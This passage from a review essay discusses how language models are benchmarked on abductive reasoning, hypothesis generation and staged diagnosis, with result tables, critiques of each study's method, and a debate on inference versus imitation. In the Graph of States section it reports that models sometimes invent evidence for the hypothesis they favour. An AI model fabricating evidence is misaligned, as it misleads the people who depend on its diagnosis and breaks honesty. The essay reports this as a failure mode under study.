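He et al. took 100 problems from each of four collections. In List Functions, a hidden rule changes one list of numbers into another. In ACRE, a set of objects of various colours, shapes and materials gives either "on" or "off". In Mini-ARC and ARC-2025, a rule turns small grids into other grids. They made 1,500 problems by varying the number of observations shown from one to four.

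Nine language models wrote hypotheses for these problems, expressing each hypothesis as a sentence and a Python function. After each one, the model received its earlier hypotheses and had to write another based on a different principle. It stopped after three bad hypotheses. A hypothesis was bad if its code was unusable, if it contradicted an observation, or if at least 80% of its outputs on *S* repeated those of earlier hypotheses.

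The models wrote 50,340 hypotheses, of which 17,835 were consistent with the observations. Another 28,159 contradicted at least one observation, and 4,346 had unusable code or the wrong format. These are the averages for eight of the models:

| Model | Consistent hypotheses | γ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 71.7% | 2.27 | 0.49 |
| o4-mini | 67.1% | 2.33 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.7% | 1.19 | 0.22 |
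| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.6% | 1.33 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 18.5% | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.4% | 1.18 | 0.27 |
| NextCoder 7B | 7.0% | 1.14 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.2% | 1.07 | 0.19 |

The ninth, Llama 3.1 8B, followed the required format only 15% of the time and produced almost nothing that worked.

The two OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o4-mini, did far better than the others, but even they struggled with some problems. The share of consistent hypotheses from o1 fell from 95% on List Functions to 35% on ARC-2025. Most of the other models' hypotheses contradicted observations in the prompt. Each model could have caught this by checking its own function against at most four examples.

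Showing more observations had little effect on the share of consistent hypotheses, but it made them less diverse, as expected when fewer functions fit. He and colleagues also conclude that larger models don't necessarily produce more diverse hypotheses, because Llama 3.3 70B had a lower β than the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B. This evidence is weak because the diversity measure counts only consistent hypotheses, and the small models wrote so few of these that their averages come from a different and probably easier mix of problems.

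The models barely differed in generalizability, because consistent functions gave an output for about 95% of inputs. Some of the failures were infinite loops. No general method can decide whether a program will finish, so even testing a hypothesis by running it requires a time limit.

### Is a hypothesis wrong if it misses the gold answer?

He and colleagues report that existing evaluations, because they rely on gold answers, mark about 80% of equally plausible hypotheses as incorrect. The problem is underdetermination, meaning that more than one rule can fit the same observations. A model that sees a few observations and writes a rule that fits them all is still marked wrong if the problem's author had another rule in mind.

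One experiment took the hypotheses that fitted the observations shown and tested them on one to four further observations from the same problem. Fewer hypotheses passed as the number of tests rose, but some passed all four. On ACRE, the hypotheses that passed still gave about 1.5 different outputs per input. Passing every test therefore didn't mean that a model had found the intended rule, or that only one rule was left.

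The 80% figure shows how little a few observations can settle, but calling the hypotheses "equally plausible" is an overstatement, because they were only equally consistent with the observations. Some may have been natural rules and others strange ones that no person would take seriously. GEAR can't distinguish between them because it has no prior. It is also fair to reject a hypothesis that a new observation contradicts, but that doesn't show that the model reasoned badly from the evidence it had.

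A diverse set of hypotheses is more likely to include one that passes the next test. He and colleagues compared pairs of consistent hypotheses, scoring each by its generalizability and by how much diversity it added. In most settings, the higher-scoring hypothesis was more likely to pass the hidden tests, though its advantage shrank as the number of tests grew.

They also used the scores to train three small models with direct preference optimization. The training examples ranked usable code above unusable code, consistent hypotheses above inconsistent ones, and higher GEAR scores above lower ones. In the best version, the mix of these comparisons shifted during training towards whichever kind the model was learning fastest. With three hypotheses allowed per problem, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 6.8% to 9.5% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.4% to 6.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Much of Llama's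 improvement probably came from learning the format, which it followed 97% of the time after training. Its share of consistent hypotheses rose only from 0.2% to 2.0%.

The models in GEAR all date from 2025 or earlier, so these percentages are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. GEAR's scoring method doesn't depend on the models' age, and later work shares some of it. *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the fact that such problems have no unique answer. It proposes a common evaluation in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, that scores each hypothesis by how many observations it covers. This score can give partial credit to a rule with one exception, while GEAR rejects such a rule completely.

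### Functions that fit everything and explain nothing

GEAR gives a plain lookup table a low generalizability score because the table has no output for new inputs. But a function that stores the observed pairs and returns 0 for every other input is perfectly consistent and gets the highest possible generalizability score, because it has an output for every input.

Hard-coding the observed pairs also inflates the diversity scores. Ten functions that do this, each returning a different default answer from 0 to 9 for all other inputs, would disagree on nearly every input. On List Functions, where *S* has 14,101 lists, γ would be almost exactly 10 and β almost exactly 1, far above what any model achieved. GEAR's prompt forbids hard-coding the observed pairs, but none of the three measures detects it.

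The obvious way to rule out a lookup table is Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit equally well. The table gets longer with every new observation, while the rule "reverse the list" stays the same length however many lists it explains, so the rule is simpler once there are enough observations.

Language models probably don't follow this advice by themselves. Sun and Saparov tested them on formal logic problems in a 2025 paper whose title states the result, *Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor*. Salimi and colleagues classify the benchmark as one that checks whether the generated hypotheses are correct and also scores their quality without a reference answer. The quality score matters because a needlessly complicated hypothesis can pass any test of correctness.

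A program can measure simplicity exactly, for instance by counting the rules in a hypothesis or the characters in a function. But the result depends on the language the hypothesis is written in, which someone still has to choose. Reversing a list takes one instruction in Python and many in a language that has no lists.

New observations can often decide between hypotheses when simplicity can't. Suppose the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all give 1. Reversing the digits, dividing the number by itself and always answering 1 all fit. Trying 2 would distinguish reversal, which gives 2, from the other two, which give 1. Trying 0 would then distinguish division, which has no answer, from the constant. A diverse set of hypotheses is useful because the inputs on which they disagree are the ones worth testing.

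Some competing hypotheses agree on every observation, so a program cannot choose between them by checking. In the handwritten equations, suppose that "+" means exclusive-or, so that 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. A network could read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, while the logic program used the rules 1 + 1 = 1, 1 + 0 = 0 and 0 + 0 = 1. The system would then judge every equation correctly while misreading every digit, and no further equation could reveal the mistake. A person could correct it by looking at one image and recognising a zero. Dai and colleagues also ran the task with randomly chosen characters in place of the usual symbols. In that version, nobody could recognise a zero, and the two readings would differ only in the label given to each character.

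## How well do models explain real cases, where evidence is long or arrives in stages?

Most of the tests described so far give a model a few sentences or numbers and ask for an explanation straight away. Doctors rarely work like that. They may have to read a long medical history, decide which tests to order, and drop their first diagnosis if the results contradict it. Engineers who trace computer failures face the same difficulties.

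AbductionBench, which Salimi and colleagues released in November 2026, covers such cases as well as simpler ones. It combines 27 datasets from ten fields, including medicine, cybersecurity and cloud computing, and supplies the evidence in three ways:

- In 21 datasets, the model gets all the evidence at the start.
- In one dataset, the evidence arrives in a fixed order, and the model gives a new answer after each batch.
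- In five datasets, the model asks questions or runs tests, so what it learns depends on what it asks.

Salimi and colleagues tested eight language models on 50 cases from each dataset. Four were Qwen-3.5-27B, GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemma-4-31B and Gemini-3.8-Flash, and the other four were much smaller Gemma and Qwen models. None was among the strongest models of late 2026. In the staged tasks, where evidence arrives in batches or in answer to questions, the researchers also turned off the models' reasoning before each answer, except in Gemini-3.8-Flash, which only allowed them to set it to the minimum. They ran each staged case only once because long conversations are expensive. The staged scores are therefore rough, and probably well below what the best systems could achieve.

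### Choosing a diagnosis and naming one

DDXPlus, a large collection of simulated patients, shows how much a list of candidates helps. In their April 2026 survey, Salimi and colleagues gave models a patient's details and asked for the three likeliest diseases. In one version the models ranked diseases from a list, and in the other they had to name the diseases themselves. The table gives the percentage of patients whose disease was among the three:

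| Model | With a list | Without a list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.7% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 70.0% | 32.0% |

The test's designers ensure that the list always contains the right disease. Van Fraassen argues in his bad-lot argument that reasoners usually have no such assurance. The list also shows the model how specific its answer should be. Without a list, a model might answer "pneumonia" when the recorded diagnosis is a particular kind of pneumonia, and the judge that matched disease names was strict enough that it might reject that answer. Some of the gap between the two columns may therefore come from the grading, but probably not most of it.

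Even with a list, the right disease was often not the model's first choice. GPT-5.4 ranked it first for 79.8% of patients.

In AbductionBench's version of DDXPlus, the model has to question a simulated patient before it picks a disease. The eight models averaged 32.5%. The highest score (44.0%) came from Gemma-4-E2B, one of the smallest models, while Gemini-3.8-Flash got 22.0%. With only 50 patients, luck could explain part of this odd ranking. The simulated patient may also have affected the scores, because a program answers each question by searching a recorded questionnaire for matching words. A model that words its question unusually may get the answer to a different one.

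### Long mysteries

True Detective is a set of detective puzzles in which the clues are scattered through a long story. In one, four people are suspected of stealing an autographed second base from a school's display case. Mary Thornton had borrowed the principal's keys, went back to the case after the others had left, and was wearing a sweater big enough to hide the base. None of these facts proves that she took it, but together they point only to her.

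GPT-5.4 had the best score in the April survey, 42.9%. People who try these puzzles solve 47% on average, and the best solvers get more than 80%. In AbductionBench, seven months later, the best model reached 73.3%, far above the human average, although the 95% confidence interval for 50 stories runs from about 60% to 84%. The puzzles have also been public since 2023, so some may be in the models' training data.

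Jev, the decision system that returns a choice without writing any text, did about as well as a language model on ART's short stories but got only 36.0% on True Detective. On DiagnosisArena, which uses difficult cases from medical journals, it scored 50.7%, compared with 74.7% for the best language model. Comparing two explanations of a two-sentence story is evidently easier than weighing several against a long record.

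Models did worse, relative to people, on the murder mysteries in the MuSR dataset. Each story has two suspects, so guessing scores 50%. The culprit is the one who had a means, a motive and an opportunity, and a careful reader can check all three for each suspect. People average 92.1%. In the April survey, GPT-4o scored 68.0% and the newer GPT-5.4 only 60.8%. The survey prompted the models for a direct answer, which probably lowered their scores, since methodical checking helps on these puzzles. AbductionBench doesn't include MuSR, so its results can't show whether newer models have caught up here too.

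### When written reasoning helps

For the datasets that supply all the evidence at the start, Salimi and colleagues ran every model twice, once asking for a direct answer and once asking it to write out its reasoning first. Writing out the reasoning helped most when the answer depended on a chain of steps. On NeuLR, where the model has to supply a missing fact, it raised Qwen-3.5-4B's score from 13.3% to 68.0%. On diagnoses from published case reports, the model's score rose from 23.3% to 42.7%.

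Writing often hurt when the model had to come up with an open-ended hypothesis. GPT-5.6-Luna fell from 76.7% to 64.7% on a dataset about mechanisms in battery and materials research, and Qwen-3.5-2B fell from 34.7% to 18.7% on UNcommonsense. The researchers' most dramatic example is Gemma-4-E4B, which fell from 40.0% to 2.7% on the UniADILR dataset. They class this dataset as open-ended generation too, but a program grades it by exact match, so a model can lose points for wording a good answer differently.

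Longer reasoning also went with lower accuracy. A judge model divided each piece of reasoning into steps, and the researchers grouped the answers by the number of steps:

| Model | Length of the case | Accuracy with shorter reasoning | Accuracy with longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Under 1,000 tokens | 78.5% (2 steps) | 53.1% (8 steps) |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | Under 1,000 tokens | 74.2% (6 steps) | 47.9% (12 steps) |
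| GPT-5.6-Luna | Over 2,000 tokens | 85.8% (3–4 steps) | 33.3% (8 steps) |
| Gemma-4-31B | Over 2,000 tokens | 88.9% (4 steps) | 30.4% (8 steps) |

Very short reasoning could also lower accuracy. On short cases, Gemma-4-31B was right 18.4% of the time with one step and 78.6% with six.

Hard cases probably produce both longer reasoning and more errors, so these results don't show that models should stop after four steps. The table groups cases by length, but this removes only part of the problem, because cases of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty. To find out whether the extra steps do harm, researchers would have to stop the same model at different points on the same case.

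The researchers also compared reasoning that led to right and wrong answers in three of the larger models. Right answers drew on 72% of the observations in the case on average, and wrong ones on 61%. Whether the text moved from evidence to hypothesis or started with a hypothesis and defended it made almost no difference. (How far such text reflects what the model actually computed is a separate question.)

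Across all eight models, reasoning that ended in a wrong answer contained more unresolved contradictions, from the first steps onward, than reasoning that ended in a correct one. The judge counted a step as unresolved if something later in the text contradicted it and the model never dealt with the conflict. In one True Detective story, about a stolen book, GPT-5.6-Luna fixed on a boy called Rusty because the thief had left a note in a chapter that Rusty knew was significant. It then explained away the evidence against the actual culprit, Uncle Ezra, who controlled the book's hiding place and had staged an earlier theft as a prank.

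Salimi and colleagues call these contradictions the earliest sign of an eventual error. They might be a useful warning, but length could explain some of the pattern. Wrong answers tend to come with longer reasoning, which leaves more room for a statement that contradicts the beginning.

### Sticking with the first hypothesis

AthenaBench is the dataset in which evidence arrives in a fixed order. The task is to name the group behind a series of cyberattacks. Over four to six turns, the model reads 15 to 25 items about the group's motives, techniques and past attacks, and names a group after every turn. Many groups have several names, such as Sednit and APT28, so a judge model decides whether the answer is right.

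In 78.5% of the 400 runs, the model named the same group every time. The first answer was wrong in about 326 runs, and the model ended with the right group in only 7 of those. In two other runs, the model switched from the right group to a wrong one. Later evidence therefore improved accuracy very little, from 40% to 44% for Gemini-3.8-Flash and from 24% to 30% for GPT-5.6-Luna, and not at all for the other six models.

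Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on their first explanation. They may be right, but a model that has never learned about a group can't name it, however much evidence it is given. Qwen-3.5-2B changed its answer in 48% of its runs and was never right, which suggests missing knowledge more than anchoring. Giving the models the same evidence all at once would help to separate the two causes. If their scores rose sharply, anchoring would be the more likely cause.

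A word-guessing board game called Concept provides some independent support for anchoring. Players receive clues one after another, and the vocabulary is ordinary, so missing expert knowledge is less likely to explain the models' errors. Gevers and Daelemans found in *Do You Get the Hint?* that people guess the word more than 90% of the time, while none of the models they tested passed 40%. The models failed to correct their first guesses as new clues came in, but they also misread what the other players meant to hint at, so the low scores don't measure revision alone.

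### Asking the right questions

When a model has to gather the evidence itself, its scores are usually low. These are AbductionBench's results for its staged tasks, including AthenaBench for comparison:

| Dataset | What the model has to find | Average of eight models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VivaBench | A diagnosis, in a simulated oral exam | 34.2% | 58.0% |
| DDXPlus | A disease from a list, by questioning a patient | 32.5% | 44.0% |
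| MedQDx | A diagnosis, by questioning a patient | 28.8% | 40.0% |
| AthenaBench | The group behind cyberattacks (fixed evidence) | 19.8% | 44.0% |
| Med-Inquire | A diagnosis, by gathering clinical evidence | 17.5% | 44.0% |
| Cloud-OpsBench | A fault in a cloud system and the part that has it | 2.8% | 10.0% |

On Cloud-OpsBench, a model gets credit only if it correctly identifies both the type of fault and the faulty component, and four of the eight models tested scored zero.

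A judge model that knew the right answer marked whether each question or test was relevant to it. Suppose a breathless patient has a blood clot in the lung. A question about recent long flights would be relevant, because sitting still for hours makes such clots more likely, while a question about hay fever would not. Only 35% of the runs began with a relevant question. Those runs reached the right answer 39.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the rest, and every model showed the same pattern.

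A good first question probably helps, because it makes the next one easier to choose. But we can't tell how much from these figures, since a model that already suspects a clot will ask about flights and also get the diagnosis right. The figures also pool tasks of very different difficulty. If first steps on Cloud-OpsBench were mostly irrelevant, its near-zero scores would lower the average for irrelevant first steps even if they had no effect on the result.

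The models' questions became less relevant as a case went on. The share of relevant questions fell from 52% at the first step to 25% at the last step measured for Gemini-3.8-Flash, and from 37% to 18% for GPT-5.6-Luna. Some of this decline occurs because a model stops asking questions once it has found the answer, so the later steps include only unsolved cases. Even so, GPT-5.6-Luna and the Qwen models often continued for 16 steps or more and gained little information from the later ones.

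### Noticing a fault and finding its cause

A model can detect that something is wrong without being able to identify what. Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, separate these two abilities with a test called Elenchos. The model receives the rules of a formal system, such as the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. It can probe a copy of the system that may have one or more altered rules, and must decide whether the copy differs and, if so, which changes explain its behaviour.

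A simpler example is a pocket calculator that gives 20 for 2 + 3 × 4, when the usual rules give 14. There are at least two explanations. The calculator may work from left to right, or it may always add before it multiplies. Trying 2 × 3 + 4 would distinguish them, because the first rule gives 10 and the second gives 14.

The models Steiglechner and colleagues tested often noticed that a system had changed but struggled to identify which rules had changed. They did much worse when several changes interacted, often finding only some of them. More time to reason brought modest gains, though the researchers describe that result as preliminary. A program generates the altered systems, so the right answer is known exactly and the test avoids the problems of using a model as a judge. But the possible changes come from a fixed list, so the test is less open than a real investigation.

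Models also often miss part of the cause when they explain real events. At SemEval-2026, an annual competition for language systems, one task was to pick out the causes of an event from a set of options. Karafyllis, Lymperaiou and colleagues won it with an accuracy of 0.95, using a system that combined document retrieval, a language model and a final consistency step. When they examined the errors of 14 models from seven families, they found that all of them tended to leave out links in the causal chain and to prefer the most immediate cause or the most striking one. If a dam burst in a storm after years of neglect, such a model would choose only the storm.

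### Giving the investigation a structure

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Graph of States*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, looked at what goes wrong when a model investigates a case over many steps. They applied four general methods for organising a model's reasoning to medical and computer failures, read through the results, and named four kinds of failure:

- Evidence fabrication: the model invents evidence for the hypothesis it favours.
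- Context drift: it loses track of the investigation, repeats tests and returns to hypotheses that the evidence has already refuted.
- Failed backtracking: it keeps following a hypothesis after the evidence has turned against it.
- Early stopping: it reports a symptom as if it were the cause.

Luo and colleagues blame the first two on the fact that the model's only record of the case is a long, unstructured conversation, where guesses and facts are mixed together. They blame the other two on leaving the model free to decide when to turn back and when to stop. Their system, also called Graph of States, takes over both jobs. For a medical case it works like this:

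1. A language model in the role of the main physician reads the symptoms and lists some broad hypotheses, each with a confidence score.
2. A program selects the hypothesis with the highest score. Three other agents, in the roles of laboratory physician, pathologist and radiologist, look for evidence about it.
3. The main physician adds the findings to a graph, where arrows show which hypothesis each finding supports or refutes, and adjusts the scores.
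4. If a broad hypothesis loses its lead, the program deletes the more specific ones that depended on it and goes back to the rivals.
5. If a hypothesis is far enough ahead and has enough evidence behind it, the main physician divides it into more specific ones. The process ends when the diagnosis is specific enough.

For example, the system might start with "a heart problem" and "a lung problem", then split the first into a heart attack and an inflamed heart lining. If a scan then puts the lung problem ahead, the system drops both heart diagnoses. Contradictory evidence lowers a hypothesis's score instead of ruling it out at once, which suits medicine because test results can be wrong. The program can ensure that the system backtracks when a score falls, but it can't guarantee that the language model assigning the scores will lower them when it should.

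Luo and colleagues tested the system on 138 DiagnosisArena cases. They hid the test results, so that a model saw only the complaint and the physical examination until it asked for more. A second test used 150 real failures in Lenovo's computer systems. Every method ran on GPT-5.1:

| | Graph of States | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Exact diagnosis, graded by a person | 39.9% | 26.1% |
| At least a relevant diagnosis, graded by a person | 79.0% | 65.9% |
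| Exact cause of a computer failure, graded by a model | 70.7% | 34.0% |
| At least a relevant cause, graded by a model | 88.0% | 86.7% |

The last two rows suggest that methods failed to diagnose the computer failures mainly because they stopped investigating too early. Nearly every method found the right area, but only Graph of States usually found the cause. In one incident, a file system had become read-only, which a hasty investigator might report as the cause. Graph of States also checked the system's logs and found that corrupted data had triggered the change. Graph of States cost 10 to 12 cents a case, compared with 3 to 7 cents for the simplest methods. The most expensive alternative cost 73 to 94 cents and did worse than Graph of States.

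The medical result should be read with caution because Luo and colleagues removed 12 of their original 150 cases, whose official answer they considered wrong, secondary or impossible to reach. In some of these, they preferred their own system's answer. The removals seem well argued, and they can't account for the whole advantage. Even if we restore all 12 cases and count each as a failure for Graph of States and a success for its closest rival, Graph of States still leads by 36.7% to 32.0%.

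The other reason is that the scores depend heavily on who grades. A single clinical researcher did the human grading, which took more than 110 hours. Luo and colleagues wanted a human grader because the model judge was unreliable. When they had the model grade ten diagnoses five times each, its scores were inconsistent on four, and one of those received every possible score, from an exact match to a complete miss. AbductionBench also relies on a model judge for most of its written diagnoses.

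The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. On the medical cases, with a model as judge, accuracy fell from 31.9% to 12.3% when they removed either the graph or the program that controls the steps. These falls exaggerate what each part adds, because both reduced versions did worse than GPT-5.1 using ordinary step-by-step reasoning alone, which scored 21.0%. A more informative comparison replaced the graph with an organised text file of hypotheses and evidence. That version scored 18.1%, which suggests that the graph does more than keep the hypotheses and evidence organised.

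### From hypothesis to laboratory

All of these tests have known answers, but the only way to grade a scientific hypothesis is to do the experiment.

Google's Co-Scientist, a system of several AI agents that proposes research hypotheses, has had some of its ideas tested in this way. Google Cloud's slide presentation *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026) describes two cases. In the first, at Stanford University, Co-Scientist looked for epigenetic changes that cause liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Epigenetic changes affect how active genes are without altering the DNA sequence. Co-Scientist identified three new targets and suggested existing drugs that act on them, and laboratory experiments supported the hypotheses. The journal *Advanced Science* published the work in December 2025. In the second case, Co-Scientist proposed approved drugs as treatments for acute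 myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. Cancer specialists reviewed the proposals and chose some to test, and laboratory experiments on cells confirmed the predictions.

These are real successes at generating hypotheses, because the system wasn't given a list that included the right answer. But Google chose which cases to present, and its presentation doesn't include the number of proposals that failed. In the leukemia study, people did part of the selection. A drug that kills cancer cells in a dish may still fail in patients, as many do.

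*From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) measures proposals more systematically, using a benchmark that compares the mechanisms AI agents propose to explain scientific observations against reference mechanisms. The best combination, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.6 Sol with added scientific guidance, scored 22.7 points below the references on easy tasks and 32.1 points below on hard ones. It trailed a second set of references by even more. For two other models, the guidance made the work faster but did not reliably improve the hypotheses.

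When several hypotheses fit the data, a natural next experiment is one where their predictions disagree. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) found that this strategy can create a blind spot when combined with a preference for simple hypotheses. Suppose a researcher has measured a material's strength near 0°C and near 100°C, and a straight line fits the results. Lines with slightly different slopes disagree most at the two ends, so the researcher keeps measuring there and never discovers that the material weakens sharply at 50°C. The paper recommends spreading early experiments across the unmeasured gaps, then concentrating on anomalies once they appear. Its evidence comes from a controlled system with three variables, so a real laboratory may need a different balance between exploring gaps and investigating anomalies.

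As hypotheses become easier to produce, more of them wait to be tested. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The survey can't establish that AI caused the growth, but the timing is consistent with that, and the scientists also reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, much of which they spend on more research. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved to later stages of research. Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI has helped less with laboratory work.

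Peirce's advice to start with the guesses that are cheapest to test is therefore useful again. New uses for approved drugs are relatively cheap to test, because the drugs already exist and earlier trials have established much about their safety.

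## Do language models infer explanations or imitate them?

A language model that attributes Jenny's mess to a thief may have compared the possible causes, or it may have reproduced what people usually write about open windows and messy houses. Both can produce the same sentence, so a correct answer doesn't show which process the model used.

### The argument for imitation

Floridi and colleagues argue that current models only appear to reason abductively. Their argument has three main premises:

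1. A language model learns statistical associations between words and writes by choosing likely continuations.
2. It has no explicit representation of truth or causes, no experience of the world behind the words, and no way of its own to check an explanation.
3. Its training text is full of explanations that people reached by abduction, so likely continuations often look like abduction too.

Floridi and colleagues give the example of someone asking a language model why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model answers that the cause could be a weak battery or thick engine oil, and that the battery is more likely. A mechanic might say the same, but Floridi and colleagues say the model is following a pattern found in many written accounts of car trouble, which often end by naming the most likely cause.

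The third premise is surely true, and it helps to explain why models do well on familiar problems. The first premise supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because it describes how a model writes but not what it computes to choose its words. Floridi and colleagues themselves point out that a process can look different at different levels of description. If a man tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to wear a suit, his clothes look random to his coworkers but not to anyone who sees the coin. Similarly, a system could be predicting words at one level and comparing causes at another.

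Predicting well can even require inferring a hidden cause. Suppose a text records draws from one of two urns, and the reader doesn't know which. One urn is 80% violet balls and the other is 20% violet. After two violet balls, Bayes' rule gives the first urn a probability of 94%, so the next ball has a 76% chance of being violet. The general rule for a hidden state *s* is:

$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{past}) = \sum_s P(\text{next} \mid s) \times P(s \mid \text{past})$$

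The last factor is the posterior probability of a hypothesis about what produced the text. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses a more complicated version, in which the hidden state changes over time, and notes that the best predictor must track this posterior. A table of stored answers could replace the calculation for short texts, but it would double in size with every draw. This doesn't show that language models can infer from a messy house that a thief has been there, but it does show that "it only predicts the next word" is a poor reason to deny it.

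So the argument depends mostly on the second premise. But Floridi and colleagues accept that a Bayesian network effectively performs inference to the best explanation when it computes the most probable disease from a patient's symptoms. The network has no experience of illness and can't examine the patient, so lacking experience and independent checks can't disqualify a language model. The network does have explicit hypotheses with a probability for each. Whether a language model contains anything that serves the same function is a factual question that we can't answer from how it was trained.

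Floridi and colleagues also respond to the objection that models sometimes beat people at reasoning tasks, saying that a model may have seen many similar problems in training. That may be right in a particular case, but the same reply could be used to dismiss almost any high score. A useful test needs problems on which inference and imitation would lead to different answers.

### Abduction with the story removed

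Ordinary benchmarks rarely test whether a model infers explanations or imitates them. On ART, BERT beat chance by nine points without seeing the story. Salimi and colleagues warn in their survey that accuracy measures only the final answer, so a model may score higher by getting better at picking likely answers without getting better at explaining.

Abe and colleagues removed most of the story by testing abduction in the form of syllogisms. They combined 27 sets of terms, such as "balls", "white" and "in the bag", with eight logical patterns to make 216 problems. Each problem gives a rule and an observation. The model then chooses between a hypothesis, its negation and "neither is a good explanation", which is the right answer half the time. A matching set of 216 problems tests deduction. These are the results for the two best models, with and without eight worked examples in the prompt:

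| Model | Abduction | Abduction, where "neither" is right | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 41.7% | 0.0% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4, eight examples | 28.7% | 2.8% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, no examples | 37.0% | 0.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, eight examples | 75.5% | 63.0% | 84.7% |

Random guessing would score 33%. Many of GPT-4's mistakes on abduction would have been correct deductions. For example, if everything white was in the bag and these balls are white, it follows that they were in the bag. But being in the bag doesn't explain why they are white, so the right answer is "neither". Without worked examples, GPT-4 chose "in the bag" on every problem of this form. The models rarely chose a hypothesis that contradicted the rule or the observation, so they failed mainly at recognising whether a hypothesis explained the observation.

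GPT-4 also did better when the rule was believable (47.0%) than when it clashed with common sense (34.8%), though the logical form was the same. This suggests its answers depended partly on familiar content. But people have the same bias in deduction and can still make inferences, so the bias alone doesn't show that GPT-4 can't.

These experiments are weak evidence about models in 2026. Abe and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 3 models, and limited each answer to ten tokens, too few for written reasoning. GPT-5.4's near-perfect score on AbductionRules, where a model also has to supply a missing fact, suggests that newer models would do much better.

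### Do people and models find the same stories hard?

If models reason about explanations, they might need more reasoning on the problems that take people more time. MIT News reported in November 2025 that MIT researchers had found this pattern across several kinds of problem. Arthur looked for it in abduction, using the same 160 ART items and 120 participants as in the earlier accuracy comparison with eight models. This comparison instead measures effort, by how long people took to answer and how many tokens each model wrote before answering.

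Arthur chose abduction because the wording of a deductive problem can make it look hard. A model might learn that syllogisms with "some" and "not" usually need long answers, and write more without working through the problem. ART's stories have no such formal markers.

Long stories take longer to read, and length alone correlated strongly with people's response times (0.67). Arthur therefore used partial correlations, which measure the relationship that remains after removing the effect of length, with 0 meaning no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The partial correlation between a model's effort and people's times was positive for all eight models, from 0.197 for DeepSeek-V3, the only one not trained specifically for reasoning, to 0.552 for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B's effort accounts for about 30% of the remaining variation in people's times, but it was also the least accurate of the eight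 models.

The models' reasoning helped them answer correctly. When Arthur switched GPT-OSS-20B from low to high effort, its accuracy on the hardest third of the stories rose from 53.8% to 69.2%. The correlation with people's times hardly changed. Hu and Wang (2026) likewise found in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that the effort setting didn't affect how well two GPT-OSS models matched people's times.

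Two systems can find the same problems hard for different reasons. On a set of visual puzzles, reasoning models wrote much more when they got a puzzle wrong than when they got the same puzzle right, while people spent less time on their wrong answers. The models probably kept writing when they were uncertain, and the people probably gave up. Either habit can produce a correlation between effort and difficulty.

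Shared errors may not show that models reason as people do. After controlling for length, the share of models that got a story right had a correlation of 0.668 with the share of people who did. But BERT, which writes no reasoning, also did badly on the ART stories where people disagreed. When a story has two good explanations, choosing between them is hard for any person or model, however they reason.

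Arthur argues that the models' errors are evidence against memorisation, because models that had seen the items in training should score close to 100%. This is a good argument against memorisation of the whole answer key, because such a model would do well even on items where most people reject the official answer, and these models did not. But a model that had memorised a third of the answers and got 80% of the others right would score 87%, which is typical of the models Arthur tested. More importantly, imitation is different from memorisation. A model that had learned to reproduce typical human judgments would make typical human mistakes, so the imitation view predicts shared errors.

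### Where models and people differ

It is more informative to look at cases where people usually judge badly. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with 48 students on problems in which two independent causes can produce the same effect. Suppose a thief or a dog could have made Jenny's mess. If she learns that the dog was loose, a thief becomes less probable, because the dog already accounts for the mess. This is called explaining away, and its size is a difference between two probabilities:

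$$P(\text{thief} \mid \text{mess, dog shut out}) - P(\text{thief} \mid \text{mess, dog loose})$$

People tend to explain away too little. The students' average difference was only about 0.1, smaller than most models'. Most models also treated the two causes as independent, which people often fail to do. The pattern was broadly the same when Dettki and colleagues replaced the names of the causes and effects with random strings, such as "u8jzPde0Ig", which no model can have read about.

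Copying typical human judgments wouldn't produce these results. The models could have learned the principle from textbooks, but applying it to meaningless names is much closer to inference than to repeating a familiar explanation. One weakness was that most of the models gave less weight than people did to causes the problem didn't mention. That is harmless in a puzzle, but in Jenny's house it would mean neglecting the "anything else" row of the table.

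The prompts in these problems stated what could cause what, and models may be worse at working that out themselves. Akiba (2026), in *The Illusion of Causality in LLMs*, gave a model identical numerical evidence labeled with either meaningful words or codes. The model reliably chose the right causal structure when the labels were meaningful, but when they were codes it often chose a wrong one or changed its answer, while still writing coherent-sounding explanations. The two results are compatible if models can apply a causal structure to unfamiliar things but often rely on familiar words to find one.

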